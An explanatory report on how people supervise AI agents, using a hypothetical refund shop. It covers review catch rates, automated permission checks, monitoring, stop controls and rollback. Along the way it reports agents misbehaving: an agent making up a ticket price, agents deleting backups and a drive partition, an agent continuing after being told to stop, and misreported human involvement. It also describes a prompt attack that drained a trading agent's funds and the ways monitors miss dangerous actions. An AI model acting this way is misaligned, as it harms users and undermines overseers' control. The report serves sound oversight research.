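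Counting an agent's questions is a poor test by itself. *LHAW* (Pu and colleagues, 2026), a set of long tasks with missing details, marks questions that repeat an earlier one, ask for something already in the instructions, or improve the result too little to justify asking. The refund shop could have clerks mark the agent's questions the same way and read a sample of cases where the agent should have asked but didn't.

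Training can make agents better at asking questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a small model for each question about a real gap in its information and penalised it for irrelevant or repeated ones. The model then asked better questions and completed more tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also improved at programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something general about noticing gaps. In Anthropic's usage data, its agents also check in more often as tasks become more complex. Neither result shows that an agent will ask when a mistake would be serious.

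### Should a confident agent still ask?

A working agent should stop and ask a person when the stakes are high enough. In medicine, for example, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built a system in which AI agents act as nurses, doctors and specialists and check one another's assessments of cases. One agent chooses the expertise a case needs, and another assigns the experts to three tiers, with at most three agents in the first, two in the second and one in the third.

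Each agent rates the risk as low, medium, high or critical, gives its confidence in that rating, explains its reasoning and recommends whether to escalate. One agent's recommendation to escalate is enough to propose the case to the next tier, which can accept it or send it back with comments. Second-tier agents accepted 85% of the cases proposed to them, and third-tier agents accepted 70%. A final agent combines all the opinions, and the system can request a human doctor.

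The system beat the next-best method on four of five medical safety tests, by up to 8.2 percentage points. Removing the first tier hurt performance most, and putting the strongest models in that tier worked almost as well as using them in every tier. This makes sense because a danger the first tier misses may never reach the others. When Kim and colleagues told some agents to play down risks and resist escalation, safety scores fell, though less than in two competing systems.

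The agents were typically more confident when the system requested a human doctor than when it didn't. When their confidence was above 0.90, they had mostly rated the case as high or critical risk. The agents were reporting confidence in their risk ratings, so this pattern is less surprising than it seems, though Kim and colleagues call it counterintuitive. A nurse who is certain that a patient is in danger has good reason to call a doctor. A system that asked for help only when its agents were unsure would have missed many of these cases.

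Some evidence suggests that the doctors' help was useful. Six doctors reviewed the system's handling of 20 triage cases, which involve deciding how to prioritise patients. The system got eight right (40%) by itself and 12 (60%) with the doctors' feedback, while the doctors working alone averaged 52%. The feedback corrected four answers and made no right answers wrong. With so few cases this could be luck, because even if feedback were as likely to hurt as to help, all four changes would be improvements one time in 16. The doctors agreed moderately well on whether a case needed human oversight, but hardly at all on how far they trusted the system's handling of safety.

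AI reviewers are cheap enough to check every case first. In a small test with an older model, the tiered system cost about a tenth of a cent and took 19 seconds per case, so it could check all 1,000 refunds for less than the price of one human review. The shop would still need a person for the cases that matter most, which the decision rule can identify by combining the agent's confidence with the amount at stake. If the agent is 95% sure of a $420 refund and its confidence is well calibrated, a review saves $14.70 on average and costs $4. If it is only 70% sure of a $20 refund, the review saves $4.20 on average, just above its cost.

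## Do human supervisors catch the errors put in front of them?

Human supervisors often miss the errors put in front of them. In three experiments on AI agents, people caught about 14%, 39% and 52% of the errors researchers showed them. The rate depends on the person's skill, the time they take and the kind of error, so a clerk who knows the refund policy well might do better than any of these groups. Software that checks each action was much better than people at stopping dangerous commands. Most other remedies for weak review have not yet been tested on agents.

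### Three experiments

The lowest catch rate comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code, its coding agent, which asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

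Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one planted command, so this compares different people, but the drop is consistent with attention wearing out. Ordinary users may do better than the overall rate suggests, because they have their own files to lose, while the testers worked in an environment set up for the study. Anthropic was also using the result to justify replacing permission requests with an automated check.

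Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether people catch subtler errors. They asked 36 people who knew Python to build six small features with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two, had a defect that made the automated tests fail in two, and had a silent defect that the tests missed in two. Participants found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), even though the researchers had told them that the tests covered only basic functions.

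The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest defect to 75% on the easiest, so a detection rate depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. Participants' confidence was no guide to whether they had missed a defect. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better indicator. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

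The third experiment used an agent that browses the web to answer questions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) showed 12 employees of a large technology firm finished answers and asked whether each was correct. Judging by the reported percentages, participants recognised 36 of 69 wrong answers (52%) and accepted 33 of 36 correct ones. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

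An earlier study by the same researchers shows how people can miss such an error. Participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent had made up a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

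*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) offers some evidence from real work. In three experiments, the person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors. The agents caught many of the others themselves, so these figures aren't the person's success rate. Agents often found faults through code and logs, while the person spotted results that made no scientific sense, such as a fit to data that contained no valid peaks.

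The refund shop's $286 threshold for review is based on reviewers catching 70% of errors. If they catch only 39%, a review would pay for itself only above about $513.

### What can an approval rate show?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic's August article puts the figure at 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, and a careful person would approve those, so neither number shows that users are careless.

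Suppose two clerks each check 1,000 refunds, of which 20 are wrong, and both have an approval rate of 98.6%. The careful clerk refuses 14 of the wrong refunds and nothing else, while the inattentive clerk refuses 14 refunds at random and will probably catch none of the 20.

To tell them apart, the shop also needs to measure the share of wrong refunds and the share of correct refunds that each clerk refuses. Both measurements require cases where someone already knows the right answer. The shop can plant errors or ask a second clerk to recheck a random sample of the approvals. Anthropic suggests that a 97% approval rate means many users click without reading, but its experiment with planted commands is much better evidence for that.

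The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, according to Anthropic. This suggests that people push back when they have something substantial to consider, although some may reject a plan because they changed their mind rather than because they found a mistake.

Approval rates also leave out everyone who has switched the requests off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled. Nearly half of active users of its command-line version have written a rule that approves commands automatically, and most of those rules are broad enough to allow almost any command.

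### How do users change with experience?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (18 February 2026) gives the broadest picture of how people supervise agents in ordinary use. The researchers could follow whole sessions of Claude Code, and analysed about 500,000 of them for some of the results. They also sampled 998,481 tool calls from the interface other companies use to build agents on Claude, but they saw only individual calls, not the longer tasks they belonged to. Claude classified the data, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting it by hand.

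People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

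Other explanations also fit. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some beginners may not have found the setting that turns this off. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The study also covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start.

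Only some interruptions correct an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they corrected the agent in about 3% of turns, compared with under 2% for beginners. Nobody knows how often the agent needed correcting.

Claude often stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

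In the data from other companies' agents, a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. It is worrying that people seem to be least involved in the work that is hardest to check, though one likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

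The study can't show whether these people supervised well. A company may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. All the data comes from one provider, and nearly half of the tool calls are for software engineering, where work is unusually easy to test. Users elsewhere may hand over control more slowly or with less justification.

### How do developers and scientists check an agent's work?

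The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used agents at work at least once a week. In hour-long video calls, they described four forms of oversight:

- **Control in advance:** they set permissions and wrote standing instructions.
- **Planning with the agent:** they agreed on an approach and split the work into small pieces.
- **Monitoring:** they watched the agent run, though only rarely.
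- **Review afterwards:** they read the code, ran tests or asked another model to check.

The interviewer asked participants what they did before, during and after the agent's work, which probably made the four forms look tidier than they are in practice.

Reviewing was difficult because the developers hadn't written the code. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. After each fix they requested, they also had to review the whole result again, because the agent might have changed something else. To cope, they assumed the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code worked, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

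Some of these shortcuts are sensible, since a plan takes minutes to read and the code may take hours. But every silent defect in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment passed the tests, so a reviewer who checked only the test results would have missed them all. The developers also reviewed more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that belonged to a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations.

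After observing 19 developers, Park and colleagues applied their revised version of Sheridan's five functions to 102 Reddit threads with 12,912 comments, posted between May and August 2026. In the 30 threads they coded first, they marked 366 passages about review and 73 about monitoring. A language model had preselected threads that discussed supervision at length, so these counts reflect what interested developers discuss, not how they spend their time. Many of these developers put extra work into the plan so that they could leave the agent alone afterwards.

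Such delegation can miss errors, as fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, published by the research institute Data & Society, July 2026) describes scientists there testing agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The scientists found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

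In another task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the resulting graph still looks plausible. The lead researcher could quickly check for some other errors by plotting the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate as the fly walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The refund shop could give its clerks a similar check by showing the order number in the complaint beside the one the agent opened.

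Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know the system's limits, can see what it is doing, and have real control over it. A stop button alone provides neither of the first two. Their study covers a laboratory whose staff were looking for faults, so busy office workers would probably find fewer. Passi also worked on the interview study, so this one doesn't independently confirm its findings.

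### Why does attention fade?

Much of the thinking on this question goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation." Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people with the rare, difficult cases. But people stay in practice by doing routine work, so as the machine improves, they become less prepared for when it fails.

Of the three problems this creates for the refund desk, automation bias usually appears first. A clerk who sees the agent propose $84 starts from that figure and may look for reasons to agree with it. Without the agent's answer on the screen, the clerk might have noticed that the customer was owed $48.

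Fatigue takes longer to set in. If 2% of refunds are wrong, a clerk sees 49 correct ones for every mistake. Hospital doctors similarly stop reading computer warnings when nearly all of them turn out to be harmless. This is called alert fatigue, and the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers looks much like it.

Loss of skill may take months or years. Clerks who no longer decide refunds forget the exceptions in the policy, and new clerks may never learn them. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners in Python resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. The groups were small, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Skill at the underlying work therefore seems to help supervisors, but they get less practice at it when agents do that work.

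### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervisors need attention, judgement and knowledge of the task, but agents give them more material than they can read and fewer chances to practise the task themselves. Supervisors then approve more of the agents' work with less questioning.

Mitchell and colleagues add that supervisors' fatigue could also affect the agents. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. If tired supervisors approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could favour agents that write their summaries that way, which would make the next mistake harder to notice. This risk is still hypothetical. The evidence Mitchell and colleagues give for loss of skill comes largely from other uses of automation and AI, such as essay writing, and from people's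 own accounts.

Anthropic's February study supports a more hopeful reading, in which experienced users stop approving every action but stay ready to step in. Within the company, the success rate on the hardest coding tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Less intervention didn't ruin the results, although better models could account for much of the improvement.

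There is good evidence that experienced users are selective about when they interrupt, but not that they choose well. Nobody has measured how many errors they catch this way, or compared that with how many they catch when approving each action. Anthropic's August experiment didn't measure this either, because its testers were approving single commands. It shows that this kind of approval can be very weak, which supports changing how people supervise but doesn't support any particular replacement.

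Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that somebody is supposed to authorise. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't rule out learning. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Practice at the tasks may explain some of the improvement. To find out whether people adapt to supervising agents, researchers would need to test the same supervisors with known errors over many months.

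### Which remedies have researchers measured?

| Remedy | Has anyone measured it with agents? | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer requests | Indirectly | Testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many requests |
| Better explanations | Yes, in a small study | People worked faster but weren't clearly more accurate |
| Planted errors | As a test of reviewers, but not as a way to improve them | They reveal misses that approval rates hide |
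| Tracking refusals and response times | Partly | People spent longer on tasks where they resolved a defect |
| Rotation and breaks | Not in these studies | No result |
| Automated first review | Yes | It blocked 89% of dangerous commands that people mostly approved |

Fewer requests should help with fatigue, but the comparison between early and late requests doesn't prove it. Testing this would require giving one group fewer requests than another and counting the errors each group lets through. The shop already applies the idea by using tiers to send clerks 270 refunds a day instead of 1,000.

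Better explanations have been disappointing so far. In their final study, with 12 participants, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Participants found errors faster, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

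Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to record their own answer before they see the agent's. This addresses automation bias because the clerk has no proposed figure to start from. The clerk must also repeat the agent's work, so the shop might require this only for large refunds or a small sample.

Planted errors are the best way to measure clerks' catch rate. Suppose the shop adds five fake refunds with errors to the 270 refunds that clerks check each day, and the payment system blocks the fake ones even if a clerk approves them. If clerks catch 70 of the 100 planted errors over 20 days, their true catch rate is probably between about 61% and 79%. Checking the fakes takes only five minutes a day, but they have to resemble real mistakes, and clerks should know that the shop uses them.

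It is less clear whether planted errors also keep people alert. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the experiment found no overall difference in how often participants resolved silent defects before and after a visible failure. If the effect is real, one planted error a week won't keep a clerk alert for long.

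Refusal rates and response times are easier to collect, because the software can record them during normal work. A clerk who approves complicated refunds as quickly as simple ones deserves a closer look, but a clerk who knows that the shop measures response time can wait before clicking. In the same experiment, people spent a larger share of their time without typing when they resolved a defect (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Neither eye movements nor heart rate was a reliable signal. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that managers could use such records for workplace surveillance.

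Rotation and breaks may reduce fatigue, but they can't solve the whole problem, because Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Rotating between supervising and doing the work by hand might also preserve skill, which breaks alone can't do.

Automated first review has the strongest results. In Anthropic's auto mode, a separate AI check reviews actions before they take effect, except low-risk ones such as reading files. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower step reasons about them. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking a person.

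Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment, including 800 that people had approved. People stopped only six of the commands it allowed, so using both would have caught 943, or 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands.

The check did less well in other tests. Anthropic found that it missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. It usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. Employees had refused some of the 52 actions themselves, so the test can't show whether the check outperforms careful people. Anthropic concedes that the check may be worse than a person who carefully reviews every action.

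Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, since users chose their own mode and may have done different kinds of work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in ordinary use.

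If a check worked as well on refunds, which nobody has tested, it would flag about 18 of the shop's 20 daily mistakes, along with four correct refunds. A clerk could investigate those 22 cases thoroughly. About two mistakes would remain among the other 978 refunds, and asking clerks to read all of those would recreate Bainbridge's problem in an extreme form. It would be a better use of their time to review a small random sample, along with planted errors to measure how well they and the automated check perform.

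Deployers can also compare agents by how much human review each one needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. For a shop that handles 1,000 tasks a day, the difference would be 96 reviews a day. An agent whose mistakes are easier to identify may therefore be a better choice than one that makes slightly fewer mistakes.

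## How are a working agent's mistakes found, stopped and undone?

Deployers find an agent's mistakes through automated alerts, audits and complaints. They stop the agent by cutting off its access, and undo what they can using saved records or compensating actions. Stopping is the easiest step to make reliable, as long as the shutoff works outside the model. Finding rare errors can take weeks, and nobody can fully undo an action once people outside the company have relied on it.

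Suppose a customer of the online shop orders an $18 teapot and a $27 lamp, and only the teapot arrives broken. The shop's software supplier has just released a faulty update, so the agent refunds the whole $45. It also records the lamp as returned and emails the customer to confirm. The website now offers a lamp that isn't in the warehouse, and a second customer buys it. No clerk saw the refund, because the agent may refund up to $50 without approval, and the first customer has no reason to complain. Assume the agent makes this kind of mistake in 0.5% of the 700 small refunds it pays each day, which is three or four mistakes a day.

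### Logs and alerts

Any search for the mistake starts with the log. A useful entry would give the order number, the item in the complaint, the amount, the time and the version of the agent. Many companies lack such records. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) describes a very small survey by theCUBE Research, in which 11 of 25 technology and security leaders acknowledged gaps in their ability to reconstruct what agents had done across systems. The software may be part of the cause. In *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, the non-profit Partnership on AI found that the frameworks companies use to build agents do not consistently generate the records needed for monitoring.

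A person or an automated system also has to read the log. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or escalates to a person. How much an agent needs this depends on the stakes, whether its actions can be reversed, and what its design allows, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. The refund agent has a fixed set of tools, which limits the ways it can fail. But it handles customers' financial data, pays out money and sends messages, so it needs fairly close monitoring.

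Partnership on AI recommends checks before an action, during execution and across several steps. Before each payment, the shop's software could compare the refund with the price of the item in the complaint. That would catch the mistake with the lamp, but only if somebody had thought of the check in advance. A more general alarm that counts refunds for whole orders of several items would probably miss it. If the shop normally pays 36 of these refunds a day, the fault raises the number to about 40, and chance alone often moves it by about six.

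Monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. Poorly calibrated monitoring may also miss critical failures or overwhelm the people who answer its alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that mature infrastructure for monitoring agents at scale does not yet exist. Srikumar also co-wrote the Partnership on AI report, so the two sources aren't independent.

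*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests that a monitor should look for evidence of errors that agents haven't acted on. The researchers had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by groups of agents. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. The annotations suggest that an independent checker reading the unused evidence could have found the error in 74% of the runs, although the researchers didn't rerun the agents with one.

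A simple alarm is enough to catch some failures. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A rule that alerts a person after ten turns without progress would have ended the wait much sooner.

### How many actions should an audit check?

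Audits can find mistakes that the alarms miss, but a small random sample will usually miss rare ones. If a share *p* of actions is bad and a clerk checks *n* of them at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one is:

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

For the lamp fault, *p* is 0.005:

| Refunds checked | Chance of including at least one bad refund |
|---|---|
| 50 | 22% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 300 | 78% |
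| 600 | 95% |

A clerk who checks 50 refunds a day needs 12 days to reach 600. By then the agent will have made about 42 of these mistakes and, at $27 each, overpaid by about $1,100.

This assumes that the clerk recognises every bad refund. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers fixed only 39% of silent defects. If the clerk notices bad refunds at the same rate, the shop needs to check about 1,500 refunds, which takes a month.

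A targeted audit can be much faster. The clerk could read all 40 of the day's refunds for whole multi-item orders in 40 minutes, including that day's three or four mistakes. But the shop has to suspect this group first. It might reasonably split the clerk's time between suspicious groups and a random sample, which can turn up problems nobody expected.

Once the clerk finds one bad refund, the shop can search the log for others like it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. When someone discovers a bad record, they can follow its links to a limited list of effects to repair. The shop could list every refund issued since the update that covered several items when the complaint mentioned only one.

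### Stopping the agent

The shop can stop the agent in three ways. It can pause the agent, which holds any new tool calls but keeps its working memory so staff can see what it was doing. It can revoke the passwords or tokens the agent uses to reach the payment system, which works even if the program keeps running. It can also shut down the program.

Pausing an agent, revoking a credential or shutting the agent down may not stop everything. A payment that the bank has already accepted will still go through if the agent is paused. Revoking one credential doesn't help if the agent can find another, as the PocketOS agent did. A shutdown may erase working memory that investigators need, and jobs the agent has scheduled elsewhere may still run. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who reached a trading agent's dashboard and used deceptive prompts to make it move funds. Nobody saw the queued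 instructions until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency had left the wallet. A stop control should therefore hold queued instructions as well as current ones.

For the lamp fault, the shop could pause refunds only on orders with several items and let the agent handle the rest. Wang and colleagues found that products rarely offer an option between full operation and none. The design company Figma, for example, disabled its entire Make Design feature when the tool kept reproducing Apple's Weather app.

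People need a way to stop an agent that does not depend on the channel through which it takes instructions. An agent might not read a chat message until it has finished a step, and might carry on even then, as OpenClaw did. An incident-management bot at an Australian telecommunications firm likewise kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff were trying to stop it. In the incidents Wang and colleagues described, people who regained control generally did so from outside, for example through a second device or an administrator.

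The refund shop should put its stop control in the payment system, which can block the agent's requests whatever the model produces. Staff should be able to use the control from a phone, with a login the agent doesn't have.

They also need to practise responding to incidents. Of the 25 leaders in theCUBE's survey, 19 had agents in production, and none of those 19 let agents take high-risk actions without a person involved. But only four of the 25 had tested an AI incident scenario. Faye reports that Dave Vellante, theCUBE's chief analyst, compared this with how companies used to test switching to a backup system but not switching back.

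### Restoring the agent or reversing its effects

The supplier may be able to reinstall last week's version of the agent within minutes. That should prevent new mistakes of this kind, but the first customer still has the extra $27 and the stock count is still wrong.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state may not correct its behaviour. In 35 of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, going back to just before the error would have been enough. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated the error.

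A restored agent can also repeat actions that worked the first time. If the shop restores the agent's memory to its 9:00 state, the agent has no record of a refund it paid at 9:05 and may pay it again. Payment systems often prevent duplicates by attaching a key to each request and ignoring any later request with the same key. But a language model may word the same request differently the second time, which would change a key based on the wording. The shop's software should build the key from the complaint number and the item, which stay the same.

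### Four ways to undo a refund

A snapshot is a saved copy of data at one moment. If the shop copies its order database every hour, it can restore the copy from before the mistake, and the database will again show the lamp as delivered. But everything entered after that copy was made will disappear, including other customers' orders. The money won't come back either, because the shop's snapshot doesn't cover the bank's records.

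A transaction log lets staff reverse a single change. The log records the old and new value of each field, so it shows that the agent changed the lamp's status from "delivered" to "returned". Staff can change the status back and take one lamp off the stock count, but they should first check that nobody has edited the same fields since.

Delayed execution holds an action for a set time so that people can cancel it if they find a mistake. If a shop holds its agent's refunds and confirmation emails until 6 p.m. and a clerk finds a fault at 4 p.m., the shop can cancel that day's wrong refunds before they go out. Every customer waits a few hours longer, which is usually acceptable for refunds but would be unacceptable for an agent that blocks stolen bank cards.

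Compensating actions deal with effects that have already reached people outside the shop. The shop can ask the first customer to return the $27, but letting them keep it may be cheaper than spending a clerk's time and possibly losing the customer. The shop can give the second customer a refund and an apology, or find a lamp elsewhere. Neither customer is back where they started, so the owner has to decide what result is good enough.

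### Can an agent undo its own work?

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argued that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than to check the action beforehand. It proposed letting agents act first, with an undo function where possible and "damage confinement" elsewhere. For example, the software could copy an email before deleting it, while a user worried about wrong messages could let the agent read emails but not send them. The paper also suggested grouping actions so the system needn't store a separate version after every step.

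Later systems borrowed the saga, a database technique from 1987 that breaks a long job into small steps and gives each one a compensating action. For example, if an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't book a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. In SagaLLM (2025), a language model plans the job and its compensating actions in advance, and the software runs those actions in reverse order if something fails. *POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, which has a separate undo agent that keeps a stack of executed actions. STRATUS uses a severity score to decide whether to keep or reverse each group of actions.

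*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that handles most of the recovery work outside the agent's own reasoning. The software logs every tool call. If a call fails, it retries where that might help, then looks for an alternative tool. If that also fails, it runs the compensating actions and gives the agent a summary of what happened.

In simulated retail customer service, RAC succeeded in 100% of runs, SagaLLM in 98% and an ordinary agent in 90%. An agent could also succeed by declining a task, as long as it left no unwanted effects. The differences were larger on three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention. The researchers ran each task three times per model, which gives these totals:

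| System | Successes with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Successes with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Agent with recovery instructions in its prompt | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SagaLLM | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| RAC | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

RAC was clearly ahead with the weaker model, but with the stronger one it did no better than an agent with good instructions. With GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs of a group booking test in which the third reservation always failed and the agent had to cancel the first two. The comparison is rough because there were few runs and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before testing it. SagaLLM also undid far too much, carrying out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations in one test without the usual limits.

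RAC would help less with the lamp. It starts a recovery when a tool reports an error or a user-written check detects a problem, but the wrong refund goes through without any error. RAC also treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating action for it. If the email tool had no such action, RAC would treat the mistaken confirmation as harmless. It would be safer to assume that a tool without a compensating action does have side effects.

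Ways to undo an agent's actions are still uncommon in agent research. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works (6%). *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) identifies rollback as the largest gap between its design and what current production software can do. In that design, permission for an action includes how to correct it, so a rule that lets an agent pay a refund would also include how to correct a mistaken one.

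### How often is an action irreversible?

Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these judgements from individual calls, some of which may have been simulations. If calls were independent, a run of 100 would have about a 55% chance of containing at least one irreversible call (1 − 0.992^100).

Real calls are not independent, so the true share of runs with an irreversible call could be very different. A run of 100 calls contains an average of 0.8 irreversible ones, so the share could be anywhere from 0.8%, if those calls were all in runs that did nothing else, to 80%, if no run had more than one. The refund agent makes irreversible calls far more often than average because it sends an email with every refund. If it makes three calls per refund, a third of its calls are irreversible.

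Most irreversible actions are not mistakes. If 2% of them were wrong, a run of 100 independent calls would have about a 1.6% chance of containing an irreversible mistake.

Counting tools instead of calls gives a less reassuring figure. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools from 20 software services into five classes. The examples in the right-hand column apply their classes to the shop:

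| Class | What it means | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading an order |
| Restorable | The agent can put back a saved state that nobody outside has seen | Editing an internal note |
| Compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Cancelling unused store credit |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Recovering money paid to a card |
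| Irreversible | The action discloses or destroys something for good | Emailing a customer |

Their draft labels put 115 tools (21%) in the irreversible class. This is compatible with Anthropic's 0.8%, since agents may read records far more often than they send or delete things. The labels are debatable. Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with suggestions from an AI, and only 75 ratings matched the draft. Another 67 moved the tool to a class for actions that are harder to undo.

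Researchers disagree about whether deleting sent content undoes the sending. Patil and colleagues give deleting a Slack message as an example of undo. Waghmare and Sufi classify deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete it later, because the recipients may already have read it. Waghmare and Sufi's view seems right for the refund email.

### Where rollback fails

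Rollback fails if the agent can destroy the backup. PocketOS lost its recent backups because they were on the volume its agent deleted. Wang and colleagues describe how Google's coding agent Antigravity deleted an entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. The shop should keep its backups under a separate account that the agent has no credentials for.

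Rollback also can't undo effects on people outside the system. Another agent, while testing what it could do with a booking service, removed a stranger from a waiting list. When its user asked it to undo this, it reported that it couldn't restore the person's place. The shop has the same problem with the customer who bought the missing lamp.

A third difficulty is that people keep working after the mistake. *AI Resilience Part 5*, a post by the backup software company HYCU, gives the example of an agent that wrongly downgrades a possible sale. The sales forecast changes, and another system reassigns staff. Meanwhile, a salesperson adds notes from a customer meeting to the same record. Restoring the old record could erase the notes and leave the forecast and staffing wrong. HYCU has products to sell, but it sensibly advises working out what should be true now instead of restoring what was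 true before the mistake.

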